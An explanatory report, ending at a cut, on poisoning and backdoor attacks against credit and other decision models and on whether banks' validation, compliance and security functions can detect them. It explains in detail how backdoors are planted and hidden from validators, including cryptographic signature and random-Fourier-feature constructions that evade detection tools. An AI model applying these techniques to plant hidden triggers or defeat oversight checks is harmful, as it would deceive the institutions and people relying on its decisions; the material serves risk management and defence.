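# Adversarial machine-learning expertise in the compliance and risk functions of high-risk AI deployers

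## Training-time manipulation and the functions that manage model risk

Training-time manipulation is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model before anyone uses it. An attacker can tamper with the training data, the model's pre-trained components, the training code, or the weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Researchers treat it as part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. It matters most where models help make decisions about people, such as when a bank scores loan applicants, an insurer screens claims, a hospital ranks patients by urgency, or a benefits agency chooses files to inspect. European law calls these institutions deployers because they use an AI system under their authority. It calls a firm that develops a system and supplies it under its own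 name a provider. A bank that trains its own credit model is both a deployer and a provider.

Banks already employ people to check models. Their discipline, model risk management, developed to address models that are wrong by accident or that staff use for the wrong purpose.

### Forms of attack

The usual reference for classifying these attacks is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of the AI 100-2 taxonomy, which NIST, the US standards institute, published in March 2025. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. At the training stage, an attacker may control some of the records, their labels (the recorded right answers, such as "repaid" or "defaulted"), the model's parameters or the source code. The taxonomy calls all attacks at this stage "poisoning". Data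 poisoning adds or changes training records, and model poisoning tampers with the model's parameters or with a pre-trained component.

Some poisoning makes the whole model worse. In an early demonstration on spam filters, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on it began to block legitimate messages. Flipping the labels on training records has a similar effect, though an attacker may have to flip a large share of them. Vassilev and colleagues note that this damage usually shows in the standard performance figures, so an institution that tests its models at all has a fair chance of noticing it.

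Targeted poisoning changes the model's output for a few chosen cases. An attacker who controls labels needs only to insert several records that resemble the target and have the wrong label. A broader variant targets everyone who shares a few features, such as self-employed applicants in one district. For this, the attacker needs little knowledge of the model and a number of poisoned records proportional to the size of the group. Vassilev and colleagues report an impossibility result for defences against this variant.

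A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a feature or combination of features that the attacker chose. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) states the attacker's aim as two conditions. If *f* is a clean model, *f\** is the backdoored one, and *T(x)* is the input *x* with the trigger added, then *f\*(x)* ≈ *f(x)* for ordinary inputs, and *f\*(T(x))* equals the attacker's chosen answer for any *x*. A good backdoor therefore has both high clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and a high attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer.

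A backdoor attacker has to act twice, once during training and again when presenting the trigger. In the NIST taxonomy, backdoors are the only attacks that require control at both stages. A loan applicant can easily carry out the second step when filling in the application form.

Model poisoning can produce any of these effects even if the institution's own data contains no bad records. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies, uses the term specifically for tampering with pre-trained components used in training. NIST uses it more broadly to include malicious updates in federated learning, where several institutions train a joint model by sending updates to a central server. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, lists credit-risk, fraud and money-laundering models among the targets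 studied in research on this kind of attack.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input once the model is in use and leaves training alone. To the lending desk, an evasion attempt and an application that triggers a backdoor may look the same, since both are forms with carefully chosen values. But evasion exploits a weakness the model already had, which the attacker must find, often by sending the model many trial queries, whereas a backdoor is a weakness the attacker planted. After a backdoor, the institution therefore has to ask where the model and its data came from and which other models drew on the same source.

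### Points of entry

Vassilev and colleagues concede that poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over the training process. The difficulty depends on where an institution gets its data and models.

- Collected data. Publishers of large web datasets often distribute a list of addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace what they serve. A lender collects most of its records from its own customers, some of whom are fraudsters.
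- Labels. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, gives the example of an attacker who marks fraudulent transactions as legitimate. In what researchers call a clean-label attack the attacker does without this access and changes only the inputs.
- Vendors. Banks buy market data, credit references and money-laundering watchlists from outside, and they also buy finished models or pay others to train them. FINOS warns that a compromised feed can carry poisoned data into a bank that has no idea of it.
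- Fine-tuning. An institution that adapts someone else's model with further training on its own data inherits that model's history. Vassilev and colleagues cite attacks in which a backdoor survived the buyer's fine-tuning.
- Retraining. A model that learns continually from new cases gives the attacker repeated chances. Zeng and colleagues describe attacks that move the boundary between accepted and rejected cases a little with each update.

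The attacker need not be a sophisticated outsider. The motivating case in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) is a person who wants a loan and arranges for the model to predict that they will repay it. The paper considers attacks through an untrusted firm that trains the model and through a data source that the attacker partly controls.

### Model risk management and the three lines

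Model risk is the possibility of loss from decisions based on a model's output, whether the model is faulty or someone has misused it. Model risk management is how an institution inventories, validates, monitors and governs its models. The inventory helps the institution trace the effects of poisoning. If five models draw on the same bureau file, corruption in that file reaches all five, and without an inventory nobody knows which models are affected.

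Validation is the review of whether a model is sound and performs as intended, and it normally takes place before first use. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other US bank regulators in April 2026, divides validation into three components. To assess conceptual soundness, reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions, choice of data and the developers' own tests. In outcomes analysis, they compare the model's outputs with what later happened, such as predicted with actual defaults. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs well as customers, products and markets change. Reviewers of a vendor's model may have to do all this without the code or the underlying data, which the vendor can treat as proprietary.

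These procedures are based on the idea of effective challenge, which means critical review by people who have the expertise to find a fault, enough independence to report it, and the standing to get the model changed. All three are necessary, so a review is not effective challenge if the business can ignore the expert who conducts it, or if the reviewer is independent but cannot follow the mathematics.

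Institutions commonly divide these duties by the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) maintains the model and published a revision in July 2026 as one of its *Statements of Position*. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises the revised roles. Managers and operational staff form the first line, which owns the risk and runs the daily controls. Specialised risk functions form the second, which advises, monitors and challenges the first. Internal audit is the third, and it gives the board an independent view of whether the arrangements work, without taking management decisions. For a credit model, the first line would be the lending business and its data scientists. Model validation and compliance usually sit in the second line. An older description by IIA UK also puts IT control departments there, though the engineers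 who run a bank's defences day to day are doing first-line work.

Three of these teams might claim manipulation of models as their business, and each normally looks at something else.

A security team monitors who can log in, who can change files, and which software has known vulnerabilities. It can protect a training database against intruders and scan a downloaded model file for malicious code. Vassilev and colleagues think such scanning is useful against some supply-chain risks but insufficient for finding a poisoned model, because the harm lies in what the weights have learned. Poisoned records may also arrive without any intrusion, as ordinary applications from people entitled to submit them. The European draft similarly covers only weaknesses particular to AI and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards.

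A validation team monitors a model's performance and knows the model better than anyone outside the development group. Its members usually suspect bad assumptions, too little data and overconfident developers.

A compliance team checks whether the institution's use of the model obeys the law and its own policies. In lending, this includes checking for discrimination, and FINOS points out that poisoning can amplify bias in credit scoring until the lender is in breach. Comparing approval rates between groups could expose poisoning that lowers a whole group's scores, but twenty approvals that should have been refusals would hardly change those rates.

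### A credit model and 10,000 held-out applicants

Suppose a lender trains a credit model on 100,000 past loans, and an employee at a data supplier has added the same pattern to 1,000 of them: 37 months at the current address, a loan of exactly 7,450, and "household appliances" as the purpose. Each value is ordinary by itself. All 1,000 records are labelled "repaid". The model learns the usual relations between income, debt and default, but also that this combination means repayment.

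The validators now test the model on 10,000 applicants whose records the developers held out of training. It classifies 8,698 of them correctly, and a clean model would have classified 8,700 correctly. Nobody has the clean model to compare it with, and the difference is far smaller than the sampling error, which at 87% accuracy on 10,000 cases is √(0.87 × 0.13 / 10,000), about 0.34 percentage points, or 34 applicants. If the trigger combination occurs by chance in one genuine application per million, the probability that none of the 10,000 contains it is about 99%. A sample a hundred times larger would contain it about once. The test is a sound measure of accuracy on people like those in the sample, but none of them has the trigger, so the test never activates the hidden rule.

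The result can be even more misleading if the held-out records come from the same contaminated file. About 100 of the 10,000 would then carry both the trigger and the false label "repaid", so the scoring program would count the model's predictions of repayment as correct. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) presents attacks that use this sort of effect deliberately. Across three tasks and five attack scenarios, they raised models' benchmark scores while planting a backdoor, which gives developers a reason to adopt the poisoned data.

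Experiments on public datasets support this example. Pleiter and colleagues, whose data included a set of loans, picked the three most influential features in each dataset and set each to its most common value, after checking that no clean record had all three values together. With at most 3% of the training records poisoned, the attack success rate was close to 100% in most cases. Accuracy on clean data stayed near that of unpoisoned models, which was only 66 or 67% on the loan data. The ranking of features by importance also changed little, so a reviewer who checked which features drive the model's decisions would have noticed little wrong.

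Tajalli and colleagues ran a similar test on 11,162 bank-marketing records with XGBoost, a decision-tree method widely used commercially. With 1% of the data poisoned, accuracy on clean inputs was between 84.7 and 84.9%, compared with 85 to 86% for models trained on clean data. The trigger worked on 93.6 or 95.2% of inputs, depending on which prediction the attacker wanted. Their card-fraud results look even stronger but are harder to interpret, because 99.8% of transactions in that dataset are legitimate. The backdoor may therefore contribute little to the 99.9% success rate at making transactions pass as legitimate. Both teams gave the attacker access to the training data, which a supplier or an insider might have but an ordinary applicant would not.

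The other parts of validation do not obviously solve this problem. Tests on later applicants also miss the backdoor until someone uses the trigger. Once someone does, the bad loans take months to default and then look like ordinary credit losses, unless an analyst checks what the defaulters had in common. Finding the backdoor earlier means searching for it with methods that few credit modellers have had reason to learn. One of them, Spectral Signatures, looks for poisoned records by the traces they leave in a model's internal representations. Pleiter and colleagues found it the best of the three defences they tried, but an attacker who planned for it evaded it in most cases. The attack by Tajalli and colleagues evaded it more than 78% of the time, even in the settings least favourable to the attack. Someone has to choose such a tool, run it on the right data, and understand how little a clean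 result proves. Validators have access to the model and the independence to object to it, but the security team is more used to thinking about adversaries, so it is unclear who in the institution is equipped to look for a backdoor.

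## What organisations report about their skills and about attacks

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), and only five said they had a working knowledge of the subject. At each organisation, the team spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person.

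The organisations in the sample, which was not random, all had relatively mature machine-learning programmes. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and none was a start-up. Ten were cybersecurity companies, five worked in healthcare, four were government bodies and two were banks. This group could be expected to be better prepared than the average user of machine learning.

Even so, 22 organisations said they did not secure their machine-learning systems, only three said they did, and another three, all government bodies, gave no satisfactory answer. The paper's introduction says that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools, perhaps because it includes those last three. All 28 agreed that AI security mattered to their business, but only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst said that phishing and malware were the main threats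 and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

The interviewers also asked which attack would hurt the organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model theft, and four chose backdoors, which were a separate option from poisoning. About half the answers therefore involved manipulation during training. (The published counts add up to 29, although each organisation had only one choice.) Kumar and colleagues suspect that some of the concern about poisoning comes from the fame of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse. A financial technology company mentioned Tay in its interview. No organisation chose a supply-chain attack, although ten rented their machine learning from cloud providers.

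Many respondents expected those providers to protect against attacks. Security analysts assumed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow had been hardened, and one respondent expected the seller of a machine-learning service to supply robust algorithms. Kumar and colleagues did not interview validators or compliance staff, so their study cannot show whether a bank's second line had the skills that its developers and security engineers lacked.

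### Later studies of practitioners

Many practitioners confuse attacks on machine learning with the security problems they already know. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups and asked them to draw their systems and mark where an attack could happen. One participant took "backdoor" to mean a malicious Python module. Another thought that a poisoner would have to break through Google's cloud infrastructure, although an attacker can poison some models by submitting data as an ordinary user.

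Thirteen of the 15 participants mentioned a conventional defence such as passwords or encryption. Eight mentioned something that makes an attack on the model itself harder, such as having a person in the loop, but they had often introduced it for other reasons. Four thought such attacks were someone else's responsibility, such as a client's or another team's. Seven doubted that an attacker would have the motive or the ability. One, whose product let the public upload images, was not worried about poisoning because the company had not seen much of it, though the company might not have recognised poisoning when it happened.

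Two multinational companies refused to take part after internal risk assessments, so all the participants came from companies with fewer than 200 employees. A large bank may be much better equipped than these firms, but it is also the kind of organisation least willing to discuss the matter with researchers.

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that almost two thirds of practitioners in a study by Boenisch and colleagues rated security as important or very important, but 24% had heard of none of the attacks they were asked about, which included poisoning and evasion.

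*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) provides the nearest thing to a count of attacks. It reports an anonymous survey of 139 practitioners recruited through the researchers' own contacts, social media and online communities. Of these, 24 (17.3%) said they had encountered a circumvention of their AI systems. Their descriptions support a much lower count, because nine respondents gave too little detail to identify what had happened, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary security incidents, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

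That leaves five attacks on machine learning. Three were evasion attacks, though two of the three respondents who reported them doubted that anyone had acted on purpose. The other two were poisoning attacks. One respondent wrote only that systems had been retrained to give false outputs. The other reported that employees who labelled training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and were stalling or sabotaging the work.

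Two cases among 139 respondents is 1.4%. The respondents were not a random sample, but if they had been, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2% to 5%. Only about seven worked in finance or insurance. Some people who looked at the questionnaire declined to answer it because they felt they knew too little or thought the topic was irrelevant to them, and one declined because of confidentiality.

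Another respondent described an accident that looked like poisoning. Because of a badly configured filter, one family of malware had become so common in the training data that the new version of a model performed worse than the last. The team could not have told from the fall in performance alone whether it was dealing with an attacker or a mistake.

Grosse and colleagues also asked why people thought poisoning was irrelevant to them. The most common reason, with 14 mentions, was that outsiders had no access to the training data. This is a good argument for the respondent whose company trained its models on clinical studies it ran itself. It is weaker for a lender that buys data from a credit bureau, and keeping outsiders away from the data would not have stopped the labellers, who had legitimate access.

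Respondents who knew more about adversarial machine learning were more concerned about individual attacks. Learning about the subject may make people aware of a real danger, but people who are already worried may also be more likely to study it. Organisations had more safeguards if they had experienced a circumvention or thought an attack likely. An organisation that has never noticed an attack may therefore have little prompting to improve its ability to detect them.

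*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), the most recent and smallest of these studies, surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Five had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. They described problems with privacy, general information security, reverse engineering and the evasion of feature extraction, but none was clearly poisoning. Concern about attacks was associated with an education in security but not with one in machine learning. This would matter to a bank whose validators are mostly statisticians, but 12 people are too few to establish it.

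Surveys like these are good evidence of what practitioners believe, whom they hold responsible, and whether they know of any tools, but poor evidence of whether a defence works. Nine of the 15 people Bieringer and colleagues interviewed believed they had techniques in place that would serve as defences, but the researchers did not test those techniques.

### What UK financial firms report

Financial regulators have surveyed more institutions, but with questions about AI in general. The largest recent survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), conducted jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey, and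 describe those firms, not the whole sector. Participation was voluntary, as Berchem (2026) noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, so firms with little to report may not have taken part.

Firms report understanding the systems they build much better than those they buy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems developed in-house, but only 24% did so for third-party systems. Third-party systems made up 53% of those that firms considered highly material. Legal 500 reports that for these, 81% of respondents relied on vendor assurance and contracts. If a supplier's training data has been poisoned, a firm relying on those safeguards will probably find out only if the supplier notices and tells it.

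Formal governance is now common. Lewis Silkin reports that 94% of firms had a firm-wide AI policy and 84% had a central governance or model-risk forum. But controls were weaker after deployment, with ongoing monitoring and periodic review much less common than approval before launch. This gap matters for backdoors, which do their damage once the model is in use. Neither law firm's summary includes any result on poisoning. Firms worried about how advanced AI would affect their cyber risk, but they focused on finding and patching software vulnerabilities.

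There is less evidence about the second line. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants said that second-line risk functions remained cautious about AI, and the summary suggests that a shortage of AI skills could be one reason. Several also thought that traditional model validation, which emphasises understanding how inputs lead to outputs, would not be sustainable as generative AI spread. These remarks suggest that validators are already stretched by routine checks of new kinds of model, but they do not show how many could investigate a suspected backdoor.

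These studies also don't show whether institutions have become better prepared since 2020. Kumar and colleagues counted organisations, while Grosse and colleagues counted individuals, and nobody has asked comparable groups the same questions about poisoning at two dates. The UK survey has been repeated. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reported that nearly half of the AI users in the 2024 survey had only a partial understanding of the AI they deployed. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 77% and 24% of 2026, because the wording is different and Legal 500 warns that both the respondents and the scope of the questions changed. Adoption has clearly risen from 75% of respondents in 2024, but there is no equivalent measure of the ability to detect a manipulated model.

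### Recorded attacks on deployed systems

Public databases list thousands of AI incidents, but they cover much more than attacks. The AI Incident Database, one of the best known, held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) explains that the database includes harms such as discrimination and misinformation, which can occur without an attacker.

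Records of attacks on AI systems are much scarcer. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compares nine databases using counts from July 2026. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the US research organisation MITRE, had 31 case studies, and a collection of anonymous reports had 32. Most of the databases draw on news stories rather than reports from the organisations affected. Bieringer and colleagues know of no established procedure for reporting an AI security incident. They define an incident as leading to harm, so a backdoor that a bank found before anyone used it would be reported as a vulnerability, not an incident.

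Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, is probably the most famous entry in the ATLAS catalogue. According to Kakkad and colleagues, users sent Tay harmful messages, the bot retrained itself on them, and within 24 hours it was posting harmful messages of its own. Everyone could see the attack because the users wanted an audience. Users also exploited a function that made Tay repeat whatever they typed, so some of the offensive posts required no learning.

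Another ATLAS case concerns VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files to see how different antivirus products classify them. Security companies use its files and labels as data for their own detectors. In 2020, researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware. Somebody had used a code-rewriting tool to produce many variants of the same file and had uploaded them within a short time. Antivirus products assigned the variants to the ransomware family, even though some of them would not run. The case shows that an outsider could contaminate a data source that many models depend on. It does not establish that the variants made any detector less accurate, or what the uploader wanted.

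There are more reports of malicious files in public model repositories, but many concern a different problem, which is harmful code inside the model file. Some common model file formats can carry code that runs as soon as somebody loads the file. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models with harmful code on Hugging Face, a large public repository. One gave an attacker control of the computer that loaded it. In such cases the attacker uses the model to deliver the code, and the model's predictions may be entirely normal.

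Changing a model's learned behaviour does not require malicious code. In 2023 Mithril Security demonstrated this by editing the weights of an open language model so that it gave a false answer about the first person on the moon but otherwise behaved normally. The company then uploaded the model under a name that closely resembled the original developer's. This was model poisoning, but researchers carried it out and announced it themselves. Counting files that contain malicious code as poisoned models would greatly overstate how often attackers have been caught changing what a model learned.

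None of these cases involves a credit, insurance, hospital or benefits model.

### Rare attacks or unnoticed ones

The record may be so short because attackers seldom manipulate training, or because victims don't notice when they do. The surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations, since institutions can report only the attacks they recognise. The 1.4% in the survey by Grosse and colleagues would fit an attack rate of 1.4% if victims recognised every attack, or 14% if they recognised one in ten. Mistaking accidents for attacks would have the opposite effect, making the reported share too high.

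There are good reasons to think that attacks are rare. Fraudsters usually have easier ways to make money than interfering with a model's training. One cybersecurity practitioner interviewed by Bieringer and colleagues had seen many criminals exploit gaps in AI systems with semi-automated fraud, but none who took a systematic, scientific approach. He thought they probably did not know that adversarial machine learning existed. If crude poisoning were widespread, institutions would also be finding and investigating damaged models, and the press would have reported some of these cases by now.

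This argument is much weaker for targeted poisoning and backdoors, which can leave the usual performance figures almost unchanged. Most of the attacks that people have noticed were conspicuous. Tay's users wanted publicity, and the VirusTotal uploads arrived in a burst that analysts could see. Quiet attacks would be missing from the record even if they were fairly common, because few institutions have looked for them. Most of the organisations in the 2020 interviews had no suitable tools, and most UK firms now rely on vendors' assurances for the most important systems they buy. An institution that found a poisoned model would also have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

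The record is fair evidence that indiscriminate, damaging attacks on training are uncommon, but it provides very little information about how many models contain a backdoor. The lack of reported cases in a lender's sector does not show that its own models are clean, nor does it support a consultant's claim that attacks are widespread.

Better evidence would have to come from searches whose chance of success, *d*, is known. A poisoning exercise, in which testers put known poisoned records into a copy of the training pipeline and measure how many get through, can estimate *d* for the kinds of attack it imitates. Suppose a group of banks searched 300 randomly chosen models with a method that finds half of all backdoors, and found none. They could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 2% of such models had a backdoor. If the method found one backdoor in ten, the limit would be about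 10%.

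## A bank that buys a credit model with an undetectable backdoor

A search for backdoors is informative only if it flags backdoored models more often than clean ones. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that no practical search can do this for some backdoors. Their main example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train its loan model. The proofs rely on the same kind of mathematics as encryption and digital signatures.

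### The vendor and its secret key

The firm, which the paper calls Snoogle, trains a model that approves or refuses loans based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests the model on held-out applications and finds it as accurate as Snoogle promised. But Snoogle has kept a secret key that lets it find, for any application, a small change that gets it approved, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. It sells these changes to applicants as a "profile-cleaning" service.

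Snoogle has more power than a data supplier's employee who slips in false records, because it runs the whole training process and sets the model's weights. After delivery it needs no access to the bank's systems, since its customers submit the altered applications themselves.

Formally, a backdoor in this paper is a pair of procedures. The first trains a model *f\** and produces a key *k*. The second uses the key to change an input *x* into an input *x′* that lies within a fixed small distance of *x* and receives the opposite decision, so that *f\*(x′)* = −*f\*(x)*, where +1 means approve and −1 means refuse. The change may differ between applicants, so there need not be a single trigger pattern to look for.

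The definition of undetectability compares this model with one from the honest training procedure that the bank ordered. Let *A* be any test that examines a model and returns 1 if the model looks suspicious. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

|Pr[*A*(honest model) = 1] − Pr[*A*(backdoored model) = 1]|

is negligible. Negligible means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*³ and so on as the security parameter *n*, roughly the length of the key, grows. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A tester with unlimited time could try every possible key, but with a long key this would take longer than anyone can wait.

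The guarantee also depends on what the tester can see. Black-box undetectability covers a tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs, like a bank that uses a vendor's model over the internet. White-box undetectability covers a tester who has the complete model, including its weights.

### A signature hidden in the application

The black-box construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the signing key, nobody can forge a new signature, even after seeing many genuine ones.

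Snoogle adds a signature check to an ordinary loan model. The check treats part of the application as a message and some of the application's least significant digits as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model and returns whatever decision Snoogle encoded in the message. Otherwise the ordinary model decides. The bank can submit as many test applications as it likes, but it would have to forge a signature to find one that triggers the backdoor.

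This construction works for any type of model. It requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography already depends on them. Goldwasser and colleagues also call the backdoor non-replicable, meaning that a customer who has bought one cleaned application cannot use it to produce another. Even someone who reads the entire network cannot find an input that activates the backdoor, but they may notice that a loan model contains a signature check. The construction is therefore undetectable only to a tester without the weights.

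An ordinary application form may be too short to hold the digital signature that triggers the backdoor. Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, produces 512-bit signatures, whereas a form with twenty numeric fields and four freely adjustable bits in each has room for only 80 bits. A model that reads free text or months of transactions takes in enough data to leave far more room.

A short form gives the bank little protection, though, because Snoogle could use a password. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a simple version in which the backdoor opens when certain combinations of input bits match a secret string. A random test application would match a 40-bit string about once in 1.1 trillion attempts, which would take a validation team about 3,000 years at a million tests a day. The password is less secure for Snoogle, since anyone who reads the network or collects enough cleaned applications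 can learn it, but a bank that can only send queries has almost no chance of finding it.

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports a working signature backdoor for image classifiers. The backdoor's main drawback was that the signature check added computing time, which a customer might notice.

### A tester who can read the weights

To deceive a bank that has the weights, Snoogle has to hide the backdoor in something that is supposed to look random. Goldwasser and colleagues do this for random Fourier features, a training method from 2007. The method passes each input through a large number of randomly chosen waves and learns only how much weight to give each wave:

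*f(x)* = sign( Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*)) )

Here the *gᵢ* are lists of random numbers from a normal distribution, the *bᵢ* are random shifts, and the *wᵢ* are the learned weights. Snoogle runs this algorithm faithfully on the bank's data and tampers only with the *gᵢ*. It picks a secret list of numbers *k* and draws each *gᵢ* so that *gᵢ*·*k* is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an application then shifts every wave by half a turn, which reverses the sign of every term in the sum and therefore the decision. The proof assumes that no application lies extremely close to the boundary between approval and refusal.

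The doctored numbers look like ordinary random numbers except along one secret direction. Telling the two apart is a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. An efficient solution would also let a quantum computer efficiently solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and have built encryption on them. If they are right, no efficient test can find the backdoor, even when the tester has the weights, the training data and the random numbers. Spectral Signatures, the detection method that did best in the tests by Pleiter and colleagues, would fail too.

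The paper gives a similar result for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. That proof instead assumes that it is computationally hard to do sparse principal component analysis, which here means finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

Building the Fourier version does not require a cryptographer. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built it with two standard Python libraries in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. Their backdoored model was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. After they corrected a poor choice of settings, the secret key reversed more than 99% of decisions, while a random fake key reversed about half, as expected by chance. None of six statistical tests distinguished the backdoored model from a clean one. These tests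 are limited evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because the models had at most 128 inputs, and nobody has shown that the underlying problem is hard at that size. They also did not show that their tests could have detected a cruder backdoor.

Unlike the signature version, the Fourier backdoor can be reused on other applications by anyone who sees both an altered application and its original, because the key is the difference between the two. Collins and colleagues suggest that repeated use might leave a pattern in stored inputs. But a bank would normally receive only the altered version, and would have to recognise the same shift across applications from different people.

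### Limits of the theorems

Goldwasser and colleagues summarise their results by writing that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard cryptographic assumptions, but what they prove is narrower. The digital-signature result applies to every type of model, but only when the tester cannot see the weights. The white-box results apply only to two kinds of network with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the white-box proof does not carry over to ordinary pre-trained models because their weights do not come from a known random distribution, so there is no clean baseline to compare a backdoored model against.

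Later work has extended the theory without closing this gap. One construction works for arbitrary neural networks, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling programs that is still far too slow to use. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that other recent constructions have evaded selected defences in experiments but have no white-box proof.

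*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) does prove undetectability for some deep networks. Again the attacker tampers only with the random numbers in the first layer. That layer must stay fixed during training and have fewer outputs than inputs. If the network is large enough, even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell a backdoored network from a clean one. But the effect of this backdoor is to make two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which could defeat a system that matches faces or documents. The proof also applies only if later layers don't compress their input, so it excludes a typical credit network, which reduces many values to one score. Bogdanov and colleagues add that the 2022 Fourier backdoor gives its owner less advantage than it seems to, because an attacker without the key can efficiently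 find even stronger manipulations of the same model.

Most lenders use logistic regression or collections of decision trees, and the white-box theorems here cover neither. Logistic regression multiplies each field by a published coefficient and adds up the results, so it cannot contain a signature check. A bank that insists on logistic regression and computes the input fields itself has ruled out this kind of backdoor, though the model may be less accurate.

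The theorems also depend on the attacker controlling more than the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who acts only through the labels of poisoned records cannot install a trigger rule that is cryptographically hard to reconstruct. If training on those records teaches the model the rule, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, the attack and the reconstruction either both worked or both stayed at chance. The result applies to reconstructing a known backdoor, not detecting an unknown one. If a supplier planted 1,000 poisoned records, the lender might need about as many labelled examples of the trigger to use this method, and it would have none until it suspected something.

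The theorems are also not evidence that vendors are planting undetectable backdoors. A dishonest vendor has little need for lattice cryptography when most of its customers rely on its assurances and do not search for backdoors. The US government's TrojAI programme has studied empirically how well detectors work against less careful attackers.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank may be able to make a backdoor useless even if it cannot detect it. One method in the 2022 paper is to score several copies of each application, each with different random noise added, and average the scores. If scores range from −1 to 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, a change of size *s* to the application can move the average by at most about 3.8*s*/σ. A change of σ/40 therefore moves it by less than 0.1, whatever the vendor has done to the model. More noise gives more protection but makes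 the model less accurate, and a vendor that knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out another problem with this method. A vendor can corrupt the model's answers for everyone who resembles a chosen person, and averaging those answers then returns the corrupted answer.

In their example, a tax authority buys a model to select returns for audit. The vendor could sell tax evaders a harmless-looking change of address format, such as "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street". It could also keep a secret whitelist of people the model never flags and a blacklist of people it usually flags.

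Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues propose a remedy that removes a backdoor's effect without detecting the backdoor, which they compare to washing one's hands. To score an applicant, the defender queries the model at random points on a line through the applicant's data point, rather than at that point itself, and extrapolates from the answers. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median. The vendor cannot have corrupted many random points without making the model visibly inaccurate. The method works if the true relationship is close to linear or to a low-degree polynomial.

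For yes-or-no decisions, the paper describes a method that replaces the whole model. It queries the suspect model to learn which combinations of inputs matter, then estimates their weights from the defender's own data. The replacement is practically the same whether or not the original had a backdoor.

A credit model is unlikely to meet the conditions of the yes-or-no theorem. The theorem assumes that every combination of inputs is equally common, which is untrue of loan applicants. It also requires an error rate of at most (τ/12)², where τ is the size of the smallest component of the true rule. Since τ cannot exceed 1, the error rate can be at most 1/144, or about 0.7%, while a credit model with 87% accuracy has an error rate of 13%. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also prove that for rules without any structure, cleaning a model is no easier than learning a new one. Their work shows that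 defence does not always require detection, but a lender with good loan records would do better to retrain.

### Four safeguards against the same vendor
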